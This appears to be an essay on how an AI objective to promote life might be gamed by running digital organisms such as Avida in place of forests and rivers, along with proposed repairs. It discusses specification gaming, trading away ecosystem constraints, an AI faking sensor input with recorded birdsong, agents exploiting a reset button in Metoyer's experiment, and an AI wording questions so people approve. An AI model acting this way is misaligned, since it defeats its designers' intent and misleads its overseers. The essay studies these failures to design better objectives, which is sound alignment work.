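In *Beyond the greenwash*, Northen and Wang come closest to testing how models treat living things under a narrow objective. They write that models generally protect life when the choice is obvious, but that the same models may destroy living systems when told to treat one metric as their sole objective. However, their untrained Llama model made no harmful choices on the allocation test when given that instruction.

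Nobody seems to have published a direct test of this scenario, but one would be fairly easy to run with a current model. Researchers could give the model a conservation budget, a definition of life and a list of projects that includes a river and a server running Avida programs. They could vary the definition and the credit each project earns, and separately ask the model what the objective's author wanted. If the model correctly answered that the author wanted a living river but still funded the server, misunderstanding could not explain its choice.

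## Would digital life make up for the loss of biological life?

Suppose a model in such an experiment funds the server instead of the river, and the programs on the server really are alive. Someone could argue that nothing has gone wrong, because the money has produced more living things than the river would have held. The argument runs together three claims:

1. Digital organisms matter for their own sake, at least a little.
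2. They matter as much as biological organisms.
3. They can replace biological organisms, so enough new programs would make up for a lost forest.

The third claim doesn't follow from the other two. A newborn girl matters as much as her older brother, but her birth doesn't make up for his death. The third claim doesn't need the second either, since a hundred pennies can replace a pound even though each penny is worth less. It needs the premise that only a total matters, regardless of which things contribute to it.

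An AI's objective implies a position on all three claims, even if its designers never considered them. The membership test settles the first, the credit for each organism settles the second, and adding up the credit settles the third. Under the weighted sum in the budget example, c + 3s, enough programs can replace any forest. An engineer might choose a sum because it is easy to compute, without noticing that it implies a controversial position in ethics.

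The answer also depends on which loss the programs would have to make up for. In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, Torres (2025) distinguishes three kinds of view about human extinction. On equivalence views, extinction is bad only to the extent that the process of dying out is bad. On further-loss views, the absence of everyone who would have lived later is an additional loss. Pro-extinctionists think it would be better if humanity no longer existed. A similar distinction applies when an AI clears a wood. New programs might make up for the absence of future birds, but they would not help the birds that starve when the trees are cut down.

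### A basement full of programs

Zimmer described billions of Avida's digital organisms running on a cluster of 200 computers in the basement of Michigan State University's Plant and Soil Sciences building. Suppose keeping them running meant cutting down a nearby wood. Whether the organisms would make up for the loss of the wood depends on what has intrinsic value, meaning value for its own sake.

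Thiel, Bergmann and Grey (2003), in *A case for investigating the ethics of artificial life*, noted that some environmental ethicists include organisms without feelings in the moral community, but found little discussion of "digital biota". Owe, Baum and Coeckelbergh (2022), in *Nonhuman Value*, surveyed the possible answers for both natural and artificial things and still found large gaps, so most of the entries in this table are inferences from general principles.

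| What has intrinsic value | Do the programs count? | Could they replace the wood? |
|---|---|---|
| Every living thing | Yes, if they have a good of their own | Not if each organism has a claim to be left alone |
| Sentient beings | Almost certainly not | No |
| Ecosystems, species and natural history | Perhaps, as a simple ecosystem | No, because the wood's history is unique |
| Everything that exists | Yes, and so does the idle computer | Only if totals are all that matter |
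| Whatever people value | Only if people value them | Not on present evidence |

The biocentrist Paul Taylor bases each organism's good on conation, its innate tendency to maintain and extend its existence. Owe and colleagues think computational lifeforms could conceivably have conation too, but leave the question of whether any do to future research. A mutation that breaks an Avida program's copying loop is arguably bad for the program, in the same thin sense that drought is bad for a tree. But rust is bad for a corkscrew in a similar sense, so this isn't strong evidence that the program matters.

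Taylor also held that all living things have equal value. If that includes Avida's programs, ending the experiment by Lenski and colleagues, which had 50 populations of 3,600 programs each, would be about as bad as felling 180,000 trees. Most people would conclude that the programs don't have equal value, or don't have a good of their own. Critics of biocentrism had already objected to valuing simple organisms as much as advanced ones, and the millionth member of a species as much as the last.

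Even if digital and biological organisms had equal value, Taylor's view wouldn't permit replacing one with the other. He thought people have a duty to respect living things and to let wild creatures live without interference, and clearing a wood breaks that duty no matter how many programs run afterwards. Neglect is harder to condemn on his view, because a duty to leave wild things alone doesn't require anyone to restore a river. A biocentrist who only wanted as many organisms as possible could accept the replacement, though growing bacteria would serve that goal better.

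Sentientists believe that only beings with feelings matter. *Ethical Biological Naturalism and the Case Against Moral Status for AIs* (2023), a post on an Oxford ethics blog, argues that a being can have moral status only if it duplicates the physical processes that produce consciousness in the brain, and that running a program would at best simulate consciousness. This would exclude every program, however sophisticated, but not every machine. Sentientists can exclude Avida's programs without this argument, because those programs have nothing that looks like pain or pleasure.

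Sentientists, though, would protect the wood mainly for its animals, and they might not regret its loss if they thought those animals mostly suffered.

Ecocentrists and others who value natural wholes have the clearest reason to refuse the exchange. The philosopher Holmes Rolston argues that a species is a unique form of life with its own evolutionary history and potential future, and that nobody can replace it once it is gone. Trading species for digital organisms would therefore give up something irreplaceable for something a researcher can recreate by rerunning Avida with the same settings.

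Some other things that ecocentrists value are easier to find in a computer. Tierra's hosts, parasites and hyper-parasites form a small web of relationships. Owe and colleagues suggest that artificial ecosystems may have value in much the same way as natural ones if relationships and creativity matter, and not just the absence of human interference. Programs could do even better on diversity. The philosopher Peter Miller proposed that, other things being equal, richer potential is better, which could conceivably cover a rich variety of artefacts. Owe and colleagues suggest that on some views of this kind even the candidate solutions in a genetic algorithm might count, which would include Hintze's bus schedules. They know of one author, Joachim Boldt, who considered whether people have a duty to create synthetic organisms to increase biodiversity, and he found no direct theoretical support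 for such a duty.

A few philosophers value more or less everything, a position that Owe and colleagues call omnism. Luciano Floridi, for example, sees no good reason to deny intrinsic value to anything that holds information. On this view, the computers in the basement have value even without Avida installed, and so does the wood, so omnists need some way of ranking things. If the ranking depends on complexity or information, the wood ranks far higher. A billion programs the length of Avida's default ancestor hold at most about as much genetic information as 10,000 *E. coli*, and a gram of soil typically contains far more bacteria than that.

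The last row of the table covers theories in which value depends on what some group of people or other moral agents care about. Owe and colleagues report that 81% of American adults in one survey believed that wildlife has intrinsic value. There is much less research on artefacts, most of it about robots, and it finds mixed support for giving them rights.

Whether the AI has gamed its objective also depends on what people want. If its designers wanted forests and it gave them artificial-life programs, that is specification gaming, even if the programs turn out to be worth more than the forests.

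### When artificial life deserves consideration

Witkowski and Schwitzgebel argue in *The Ethics of Life as It Could Be* (2024) that artificial organisms could come to deserve as much moral consideration as animals, or even people. They consider several possible grounds for this, including consciousness, the capacity for pleasure and pain, reasoning, behaviour and membership of a society. They think that what a being is made of probably shouldn't determine how much moral consideration it deserves.

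They don't commit to one of these grounds, and they doubt that only feelings matter. They cite the philosopher David Chalmers, who imagines a being that perceives and reasons consciously but never feels pleasure or pain. Such a being would arguably still matter. Avida's programs, however, don't seem to have any of the mental capacities on the list.

More helpful to Avida is an argument about alien microbes:

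1. People kill bacteria with antibiotics without a second thought.
2. They would not destroy microbes on another planet so casually.
3. Alien microbes would be scientifically useful, but it isn't unreasonable to think that they would also matter in themselves.
4. They might turn out to be artificial, left behind by an earlier civilisation, and this wouldn't necessarily make them matter less.
5. Artificial life on Earth might therefore matter too, depending on why the alien microbes do.

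This gives some support to the claim that digital organisms matter a little. But Witkowski and Schwitzgebel suggest they matter because destroying them would remove something unique, complex and remarkable from the universe. That is an excellent reason to preserve a forest. It would also be a reason to preserve one good example of Avida, but not to fill a data centre with near-copies.

They also observe that software is easy to copy or replace, which might make each copy less valuable. They find this idea troubling because an employer could apply it to workers with common skills.

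People who create artificial beings that matter morally would have special obligations to them, perhaps like those of a parent to a child or an owner to a pet. The creator chose to make something vulnerable and dependent, which had no say in being created. Witkowski and Schwitzgebel also recommend against creating AIs if it is unclear whether they would deserve the same consideration as humans. Avida's organisms clearly do not, but an AI that evolved digital organisms on a huge scale might eventually produce some whose status is unclear.

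If creators have such obligations, those who run more digital organisms take on new obligations and keep the ones they already had, just as someone who neglects a dog and buys a second is responsible for both.

### Welfare per unit of resources

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) make a much stronger case for putting resources into computers. They argue that some digital minds could be super-beneficiaries, which turn resources into well-being far more efficiently than humans do. Suppose the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year. That energy would then support 120 months of life instead of one. If each month is equally good, this is a powerful reason to favour the digital minds when energy is scarce.

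"Sharing the World with Digital Minds" describes nine ways in which digital minds could get more well-being than humans from the same resources. Software can copy itself quickly and may run much faster than a brain. Its designers could also leave out boredom and chronic pain, or give it preferences that are very easy to satisfy, such as a wish that at least fourteen stars exist.

None of this transfers automatically to simple replicators. The welfare that a given amount of energy produces is

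welfare = (number of beings) × (welfare of each)

Fast copying and low running costs increase only the number of digital lives, not how much good each one contains. If an Avida program has no experiences and nothing else that makes its existence good for it, the total is zero however many copies run. Shulman and Bostrom explicitly assume that suitably designed AI could be conscious, though they note that some philosophers don't require consciousness for moral status.

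They also discuss very small minds. If welfare falls more slowly than resource use as minds get smaller, the best way to produce welfare is to build vast numbers of tiny minds. An AI could misread this as a recommendation to run Avida. But the argument applies only to beings that have some welfare, and simplifying a program to save resources may eventually leave it with none.

A defender of Avida could appeal to theories of welfare that don't mention experience. On one such theory, a being does well if it satisfies its preferences, and Shulman and Bostrom think a machine could have preferences without being conscious. But they mean intelligent, goal-directed systems whose behaviour can be explained by beliefs and desires, and an Avida program, a loop that copies instructions, hardly fits that description. Another theory equates welfare with flourishing, or fulfilling one's nature. Shulman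 and Bostrom allow that a digital mind's nature might come from the evolutionary process that produced it, and Avida's programs did evolve. This is probably the defender's best argument, but it would apply to bacteria as well.

Bacteria are also a problem for anyone who argues that digital organisms matter because they might have welfare. Suppose there is a one-in-a-billion chance that Avida's programs have any welfare, and that if they do, each has a billionth as much as a deer. If all the world's data centres ran Avida for a year, the 4 × 10²⁰ programs would have the expected welfare of 400 deer. On the same guesses, the bacteria and similar cells produced in nature each year would have the expected welfare of 2.5 trillion deer. The argument therefore gives an AI far more reason to look after living things than to run programs.

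*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a forum post, objects that the paper seems to confuse two ways of outweighing humans. The paper defines super-beneficiaries as individuals who use resources unusually well, but the first advantage it lists is that digital minds could become very numerous. No single Avida program plausibly outweighs a deer, so the case for Avida's programs depends entirely on adding up tiny amounts of value, if the programs have any value at all.

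### The case for accepting the substitution

*In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, by the philosopher Derek Shiller, argues that humans should eventually let artificial beings take their place. Shiller assumes that we will be able to make artificial minds like ours in every morally relevant way, including consciousness, and that these minds could have much better lives than we do. He also thinks we should greatly improve the welfare of future generations when this requires comparatively little sacrifice from us, even if it changes who will exist. Land and energy could then do more good by supporting artificial beings than by supporting humans.

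Under his proposal, humanity would shrink over the generations, with artificial descendants for company, and nobody would be killed or forced. In a footnote, he considers it about equally plausible that artificial beings should replace all animal life, because wild animals suffer so much.

Someone who accepts this argument's premises can't dismiss it just because the replacements run on silicon. One objection is that morality is about benefiting those who exist and gives us no reason to create happy beings. But Shulman and Bostrom point out that a strict version of this principle would also give us no moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations.

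The first premise doesn't hold for Avida's programs, because they don't resemble human or animal minds in the relevant ways. *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, a commentary on a similar proposal, doubts that even brilliant artificial successors would have much value if they weren't conscious. It suggests that few people would choose to live longer as something like a sleepwalker, even if they became extraordinarily good at chess or the piano. Avida's programs, which only copy themselves and do a little logic, would have even less value than such successors.

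A different case for substitution doesn't depend on welfare at all. Someone might value evolution itself, wherever it happens, and see the server as a better place for it than the river. This would require four premises:

- Evolution matters for its own sake, apart from the particular organisms and history it has produced.
- Evolution in the computer is at least as rich as what it replaces.
- More evolution in one place makes up for less in another.
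- Nothing else of comparable importance disappears with the river.

The second premise is false for present systems, since Tierra settled into a limited range of innovations and Avida's usual environment runs out of new tasks. Better systems might make it true one day, but they won't establish the other premises, because those are about values.

Thomas Ray wanted his digital reserve to exist alongside rainforest reserves, not to replace them, though he might be expected to support the case for digital life as a substitute. He wrote that the rainforest reserves would have failed if people turned them into pasture or housing five thousand years from now, and he made no exception for a future in which digital life was thriving.

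Even someone who accepts digital life as a substitute for biological life has reason to keep some biological life. Shulman and Bostrom compare giving all resources to super-beneficiaries with giving them 99.99% and leaving 0.01% to humans. In terms of total welfare, the second policy is about 99.99% as good. They think humans might find it at least 90% as good as keeping everything, because a civilisation of digital minds could be enormously wealthy. A powerful AI would give up very little by reserving a similar share for forests and animals. On today's budgets, the share would have to be much larger, since 0.01% of $100 million is $10,000, which is too little to restore a river.

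## Can the objective be written so that simulations do not satisfy it?

Designers can exclude Avida's programs from the objective with a single word, but it is harder to do so without also excluding something they care about or leaving the AI something else it can make with few resources.

Three of the six repairs considered here change the test for what counts as life, by keeping the word "chemical" in the definition, requiring metabolism, or defining life by descent. The other three change what the AI does with the result. They have it protect existing ecosystems first, limit the credit that any kind of life can earn, or learn the concept of life from people and ask them about odd cases.

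Four cases help to test them: a forest, an Avida population, a microbe from another planet, and the paired RNA enzymes from Joyce's laboratory, which copy each other from pieces that chemists supply. Suppose the designers want to count the forest and the microbe as life, but not the Avida programs or the enzymes. Most conservationists would probably agree, though Adami would disagree about the programs.

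### Keep the word "chemical"

NASA's definition already includes the word "chemical", which excludes Avida as long as it applies to the things that copy themselves and not to the computer that runs them. The usual objection is that this restriction is arbitrary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the astronomer Carl Sagan worried about "Earth chauvinism" in definitions based on our own biochemistry. Mariscal, in *Life*, points out that defining life as "carbon-based reproducing entities" would rule out silicon-based life by fiat. The alien microbe can therefore count as life under a definition that requires chemistry, but might not under one that requires carbon.

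A theory of life shouldn't exclude things by fiat, but designers who want forests are entitled to do so. The greater danger is that the rule admits things they don't want. Of those among the four cases, the RNA enzyme takes the fewest resources to make.

The enzymes copy themselves, vary and undergo selection. A millilitre of solution containing one micromole of enzyme per litre holds 6 × 10¹⁴ molecules, or about 200 for every tree on Earth. An AI that got credit for each replicator could therefore spend its money on a chemistry laboratory instead of a data centre.

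### Require metabolism

Boden's argument that life needs metabolism suggests a stricter test. *Life is the self-regulating conversion of thermodynamic disequilibria into directed motion* (Pierce, 2022) offers a physical version that doesn't depend on any particular chemistry. Heat knocks molecules about. Most move at random, but some can flex or turn in only one direction, like a ratchet, and so can do work. Myosin, a protein that makes muscles contract, moves along a filament in this way. Pierce defines a living thing as a structure that contains, at least in part, an autonomous network of such molecular engines.

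A mule passes the test because its engines are running now, whether or not it can reproduce. The test is also practical for an alien microbe, because nobody has to wait for it to evolve. Pierce notes that the archaea, a domain of single-celled life, went unrecognised until 1977, and attributes this to the difficulty of growing some cells and watching them multiply.

Avida's programs seem to fail, because nothing in them turns heat into directed motion. Joyce's RNA enzymes are a less clear case. Pierce thinks RNA enzymes in general work by similar changes of shape, but nobody has measured the force they apply. Joyce's enzymes also only join ready-made pieces and don't maintain a body, so they probably lack metabolism in Boden's strict sense.

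The test may wrongly exclude a frozen seed, whose molecular engines have almost stopped. An AI might then have no reason to keep paying for a seed bank's freezers. The designers could write "capable of metabolism" instead, but a freezer full of dormant bacteria would also count.

Pierce's phrase "at least in part" also needs care. Read literally, it makes a data centre with a fern in the lobby a living thing, so an AI with a biomass objective might count the weight of the whole building. Even without that loophole, the AI could meet the objective by growing bacteria, or the synthetic cell JCVI-syn3A, which would take even fewer resources.

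### Define life by descent

The philosopher Carlos Mariscal and the biologist Ford Doolittle propose using "Life", with a capital L, as the name of one particular thing rather than a kind of thing. Life in this sense consists of the last common ancestor of Earth's organisms and everything descended from it. Something belongs to it by descent, not resemblance, just as looking like Queen Victoria does not make someone her descendant. Scientists can still search other planets for things that resemble Life, but on this view, which resemblances count is a matter of interest and preference.

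Pierce thinks there is no need to go this far. Darwin and Wallace built a successful theory of evolution from the organisms of a single planet, and he sees no reason why a theory of life can't start the same way.

Whether or not the proposal is good philosophy, it provides a robust test of what counts as alive. An AI might some day give a program something like a metabolism, but it can't make the program a descendant of a cell. The forest passes the test, but the programs and the RNA enzymes fail because people made the first ones.

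The alien microbe also fails, however much it resembles a bacterium, because it shares no ancestor with life on Earth. A Martian microbe might be an exception. Mars and Earth exchange tons of rock every year, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, and life could have travelled between them. Whether the AI protected the microbe would then depend on whether a rock carried life from one planet to the other billions of years ago. Viruses are uncertain too, since biologists don't know how they originated or whether they all share an ancestor.

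The astrobiologist Sara Walker takes a much wider view of descent. In *AI Is Life*, she argues that technology belongs to the same lineage of information as genes, because nobody could have built it without billions of years of evolution. She defines "life" as all objects that only evolution and selection can produce. Something is "alive" if it is actively carrying out evolution and selection, so a dead cat is life but isn't alive.

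Avida's programs are clearly life in this sense, and a running population is arguably alive too. But Walker's examples of life also include pencils and satellites. A paperclip would qualify for the same reason, so an AI that maximised life in her sense could be a paperclip maximiser. Walker is looking for a general theory like Newton's theory of motion and never proposes her definition as a goal for an AI, so this isn't an objection to her. But it shows that designers who use descent in an objective have to specify what kind of descent counts.

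The obvious choice of link in the chain of descent is biological reproduction. Writing a program isn't biological reproduction, so Avida isn't descended from Ofria. Synthetic cells are a slightly harder case. To make the ancestors of JCVI-syn3A, researchers designed a genome on a computer, built it from chemicals and put it into an existing cell. The first cell's membrane came from a parent, but its genes had passed through a computer file. The objective's designers could accept such cells because of the membrane, without accepting that a file can be a link in the chain.

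Others place artificial things between the living and the nonliving. Gómez-Márquez, in *The Lithbea Domain*, proposes a new domain for viruses and synthetic organisms, and says that a third group of artificial entities only imitates the living. *Lithbea, A New Domain outside the Tree of Life*, by the same author, lists "soft A-life entities" among the things that need classifying. *Projections of Earth's technosphere* (2024) describes the biosphere and the technosphere, the sum of human technology, as partly overlapping sets. A maize plant might belong to both, and a server running Avida only to the technosphere. *The Grass of the Universe* (2024) accepts new technological forms of life but says that they should expand the biosphere, not replace it. This condition limits what the AI may do, so a test of what counts as life can't express it.

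### Goals that stop fitting the world

All three tests assume that the AI will keep understanding "chemical", "metabolism" or "descent" as its designers did. The physicist Max Tegmark doubts that this assumption is safe. In *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2014), he imagines an AI built to maximise the number of people whose souls go to heaven. It begins by encouraging compassion and churchgoing, then learns enough about human consciousness to conclude that there are no souls, which leaves its goal undefined. Tegmark suggests that the same could happen to any goal based on our present understanding, and he includes "What is 'life'?" among the questions to settle before giving control to a superintelligence.

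Tegmark thinks that only goals stated in physical quantities are guaranteed to stay well defined as an AI becomes more intelligent. One of his examples is the fraction of the universe's matter in the form of a particular organism, "say humans or E-Coli". This goal resembles Mautner's biomass goal but counts only one kind of organism. It illustrates Tegmark's conclusion that nobody has found a final goal that is both definable and desirable.

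The soul is an extreme case, because the AI discovers that nothing matches the word. Forests will still exist whatever physicists discover. "Planet", an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia, is probably a better guide. The Sun and Moon counted as planets until the Renaissance, asteroids counted for a while in the 1800s, and Pluto lost its place among the main planets in 2006, but Jupiter was a planet throughout. Forests, like Jupiter, are clear cases, and any future theory of life is likely to include them. But an AI looking for an easy way to satisfy its objective would use borderline cases like Pluto, whose classification depends most on the theory.

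In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, Peter de Blanc (2011) had already studied what an agent should do when this happens. His example is an agent that has to keep a region at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms aren't basic or even clearly defined objects. Before it can plan, it has to translate its goal into the new model.

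De Blanc's method matches each state s of the new model to states o of the old one, with probabilities φ(o | s). The agent then values the new state at

U_new(s) = Σ φ(o | s) · U_old(o)

He tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five positions. The method matches positions in the old model to positions in the new one so that the two models' predictions of where the agent will move and what it will see agree as closely as possible. In the best result, the ends matched the ends, and the centre of the five positions matched each of the two old middle positions with a probability of about one half. The agent still wanted to stand at the right-hand end.

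This result for corridors may not carry over to life. Suppose an AI's old model sorts things only into those that are born, copy themselves, vary and die, and those that don't, while its new model distinguishes cells, RNA enzymes and programs. De Blanc's method ignores labels and compares only structure, so it might well match an Avida population to the old category of living things. The method would then build in Langton's view that life is a matter of organisation. A more detailed old model, including soil, weather and the weight of a tree, would make that mistake less likely.

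De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. He also considers avoiding the problem by defining the goal in terms of what the agent perceives, since its senses don't change when its theories do. But that would give the agent a reason to manipulate its own sensory input, for instance by playing recordings of birdsong to its microphones.

### Protect existing ecosystems first

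A floor depends less on a definition of life. The designers list the ecosystems that already exist, and the AI may pursue new life only while they stay in good condition:

maximise M(w), subject to B(w) ≥ B₀

Here M is the measure of life, B(w) is the condition of the listed ecosystems and B₀ is the minimum the designers accept. Suppose that keeping the ecosystems above the minimum costs $40 million of the AI's $100 million. The AI has to spend that first, but it can spend the other $60 million on Avida. The floor blocks displacement and the worst neglect, but it doesn't exclude simulations, so if programs were the cheapest source of credit before, they still are.

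A floor can also protect the wrong thing. If the minimum for a half-dead river is its present condition, the AI has no reason to restore it. If the minimum specifies which trees grow in a forest, the AI may try to prevent a natural change from birch to oak. And unless the list includes other planets, the floor does not protect the alien microbe.

An AI may also trade the floor off against other goals. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) describes this as "boundary trading", in which a system treats something that should be a firm constraint as one more weight to balance against others. If the AI loses 50 points for destroying a wetland but gains 60 for the data centre that replaces it, it will build the data centre.

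Some constraints can't be expressed as penalties in a single reward, even in principle. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) argues this for animals' drives, which it describes as constraints to satisfy rather than quantities to maximise. Satisfying such constraints may require an agent to choose at random, but a single reward always has a best policy that involves no randomness.

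Suppose an AI decides each morning whether a stream's water goes to a marsh or cools a data centre, with no memory of earlier days. The marsh needs the water on half of all days on average, and the AI earns credit for each day the water cools the data centre. The best policy is to toss a coin each morning. A single weighted score can't require this. If the marsh's weight is too low, the AI never waters it, and if the weight is high enough, the AI always does. At the balance point, tossing a coin scores the same as never watering the marsh. The marsh's minimum therefore has to remain a separate rule.

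A completely rigid floor would leave the AI able to do almost nothing, because almost any building project has some tiny chance of damaging an ecosystem. The designers would have to allow some risk, such as one in a thousand, and therefore some trading.

### Limit what each kind of life can earn

In the earlier allocation model, square roots and logarithms kept some money flowing to living things. A cap is another way to do this. Suppose the weighted sum from that model, c + 3s, stays the same except that simulations can't earn more than 30 points in total:

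score = c + min(3s, 30)

The AI now spends $10 million on programs and $90 million on conservation, for 120 points.

A cap on the combined total works less well. If the AI can earn at most 100 points from all life together, it can reach that limit by spending either the whole budget on conservation or about $33 million on programs. An AI with any reason to save money will choose the programs. After reaching the cap, it would at least have little reason to cover the countryside with servers, though it might build spares in case some failed.

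A separate cap for programs requires the AI to tell them from living things. Designers who trusted it to do that could exclude programs altogether, so the cap mainly limits the effect of mistakes in the membership test. An unforeseen replicator that passes the test can add only a limited amount to the AI's score. But the AI mustn't be able to create new categories. If Tierra, Avida and Flow-Lenia each had their own cap, the AI could keep raising its score by making more systems, each with a new cap.

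Limits of this kind have some theoretical support. Heylighen cites the cyberneticist Ross Ashby, who argued that achieving a goal means keeping many connected variables within desirable limits rather than maximising one number. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, design an objective that adds up long-term human power in a way that is averse to inequality and risk. An objective for ecosystems could similarly give more credit for helping a failing reef than for improving a healthy one.

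In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) also have the AI maximise their objective "softly", which usually means choosing better options more often instead of always choosing the best. They cautiously suggest that this approach might be safer than pursuing utility directly. Softness alone would do little here. In one common version, an AI picks a plan worth 10 points over one worth 9 about 73% of the time, but picks one worth 300 over one worth 100 practically every time.

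Pihlakas and Kuriakose found that language models drifted towards a single goal, which suggests that such models may not keep to a cap for long.

A bounded reward can also fail in a small agent trained from scratch. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, gave agents in a simple grid world three needs: to see new views, pick things up and open doors. The needs grew over time, and relieving them earned a reward. If D is the total need, squared and summed over the three, then the reward over a whole episode is

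(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D₍T₋₁₎ − D_T) = D₀ − D_T ≤ D₀

Each need started at 0.5, so no agent could earn more than 3 × 0.5² = 0.75 this way. Finishing the task earned a separate reward. Metoyer then added a button that reset all the needs to zero. In the grid world, this button is the equivalent of an easy-to-run simulation, since it lets an agent satisfy its needs without doing the work.

Agents fetched a key, unlocked a door and reached a goal in 71 of 80 runs without the button, but in only 2 of 80 with it. In a second task, they succeeded in 20 of 20 runs without the button and 0 of 20 with it. Metoyer checked 200 layouts of each task after the experiments, and on every one, the highest possible reward required finishing the task. The best policies he found used the button once or twice and still finished, but the agents failed to learn them and went on acting almost at random.

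This is a warning about training, but it doesn't refute caps, because a capable planner might find the better policy that Metoyer's agents missed. A penalty of 0.1 per press also restored success in every run, while in a similar test with a penalty of 0.01, only 3 of 20 succeeded. Designers could likewise penalize a life-valuing AI for each program it runs, by much more than any credit the program might earn by mistake.

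### Learn from people, and ask

In the last repair, the AI learns from people what they want to protect, instead of being given a definition in advance. It remains unsure about unusual cases and asks before acting on them. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has argued more generally for machines that stay uncertain about what people want.

Uncertainty can give an AI a reason to ask. Suppose conservation would earn 100 points and simulations would earn 300 if people count programs as life and nothing if they don't. The AI thinks there is a 40% chance that they do. Running the simulations without asking has an expected value of 120 points, so the AI prefers that to conservation. If asking costs 1 point, asking first is worth

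0.4 × 300 + 0.6 × 100 − 1 = 179

An AI that is uncertain whether programs count as life would ask before running them. If it were certain that they counted, it would expect to gain nothing by asking and would go ahead. This approach therefore works only if the AI is uncertain about the right things, and training could easily make it confident about a case its designers never considered.

The answer also depends on what the AI asks. Adami might well say that Avida's programs are alive, but he might still say no if the AI asked whether it could run them instead of restoring a river. Mariscal doubts that people can convey what life is by pointing at examples, because scientists disagree so much about viruses and other odd cases. But people who disagree about viruses can still agree about restoring a river, so the AI should learn what they want it to do and not just what they call alive.

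This repair handles all four cases well if the AI recognises the last three as unusual. It would help less with a tank of bacteria, because bacteria are plainly alive and an AI that asked only about things that might not count as alive would have no reason to ask. The AI might also learn to phrase its questions so that people say yes.

Training a language model to favour living things is a simpler version of the same fix. In *Bioalignment*, Northen and Wang found that a few million tokens (units of text) were enough to change a model's bias, and speculated that such a bias could act as a "soft constraint" in favour of preserving biological systems. They didn't know how it would affect real decisions. Their *Beyond the greenwash* instead examines a preference for outcomes that are good for people, for the biosphere and for the AI's own continued capability. Neglecting or displacing the biosphere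 would not satisfy this preference, because the biosphere would not benefit. But the paper also cites evidence that safety training often changes only the first few tokens of a response, and that later training can remove its effects almost by accident.

### Which repairs work together?

The table shows how each repair treats the four cases. Most entries are inferences, since hardly anyone has applied these ideas to an AI's objective.

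| Repair | Forest | Avida population | RNA enzymes | Alien microbe | Cheapest thing still allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Chemical" | Counts | Excluded | Count | Counts | Self-copying molecules |
| Metabolism | Counts | Excluded | Probably excluded | Counts | Minimal cells |
| Descent by reproduction | Counts | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded, unless it is a distant cousin | Bacteria |
| Descent in Walker's sense | Counts | Counts | Count | Counts | Pencils |
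| Floor | Protected | Allowed once the floor is met | Allowed once the floor is met | Protected only if listed | Whatever was cheapest before |
| Cap on each kind | Counts, up to a limit | Counts, up to a limit | Count, up to a limit | Counts, up to a limit | Whatever was cheapest before, in small amounts |
| Asking people | Counts | AI asks | AI asks | AI asks | Anything that doesn't seem odd |

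Changes to the membership test exclude Avida completely, but the AI then moves on to whatever else passes the test with the fewest resources. Changes to the measure or the decision rule limit how much the AI can gain, or the forest can lose, if the membership test is wrong. They don't determine what is alive, so they complement changes to the test.

In the first group, the word "chemical" adds little if the test already requires metabolism. Instead of requiring both metabolism and descent, the test works better if it counts anything that either has its own metabolism or descends by reproduction from Earth's common ancestor. Frozen seeds then pass by descent, and the alien microbe passes by metabolism. Avida's programs fail both criteria, and the RNA enzymes probably do too.

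Bacteria still count as life, so the measure has to account for them. Suppose people draw up a fixed list of 20 habitats, one of which is tanks of microbes, and the score adds up the logarithm of the amount of life in each. If that amount grows in proportion to spending, the AI gives each habitat $5 million of its $100 million, however cheap microbes are. A separate rule would set a floor to stop the AI from letting any existing ecosystem collapse. The AI would have to ask before counting anything new or changing the list. It could still act without asking to keep an ecosystem above the floor, since an oil spill can do serious damage before people approve a response.

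This combination would probably keep an AI from replacing a river with a server, but mostly because people have listed the river, and much less because of the definition of life. The resulting objective looks more like a conservation plan than a goal of promoting life, and Mautner might find it disappointing. An AI would need permission before sending microbes to a young solar system.
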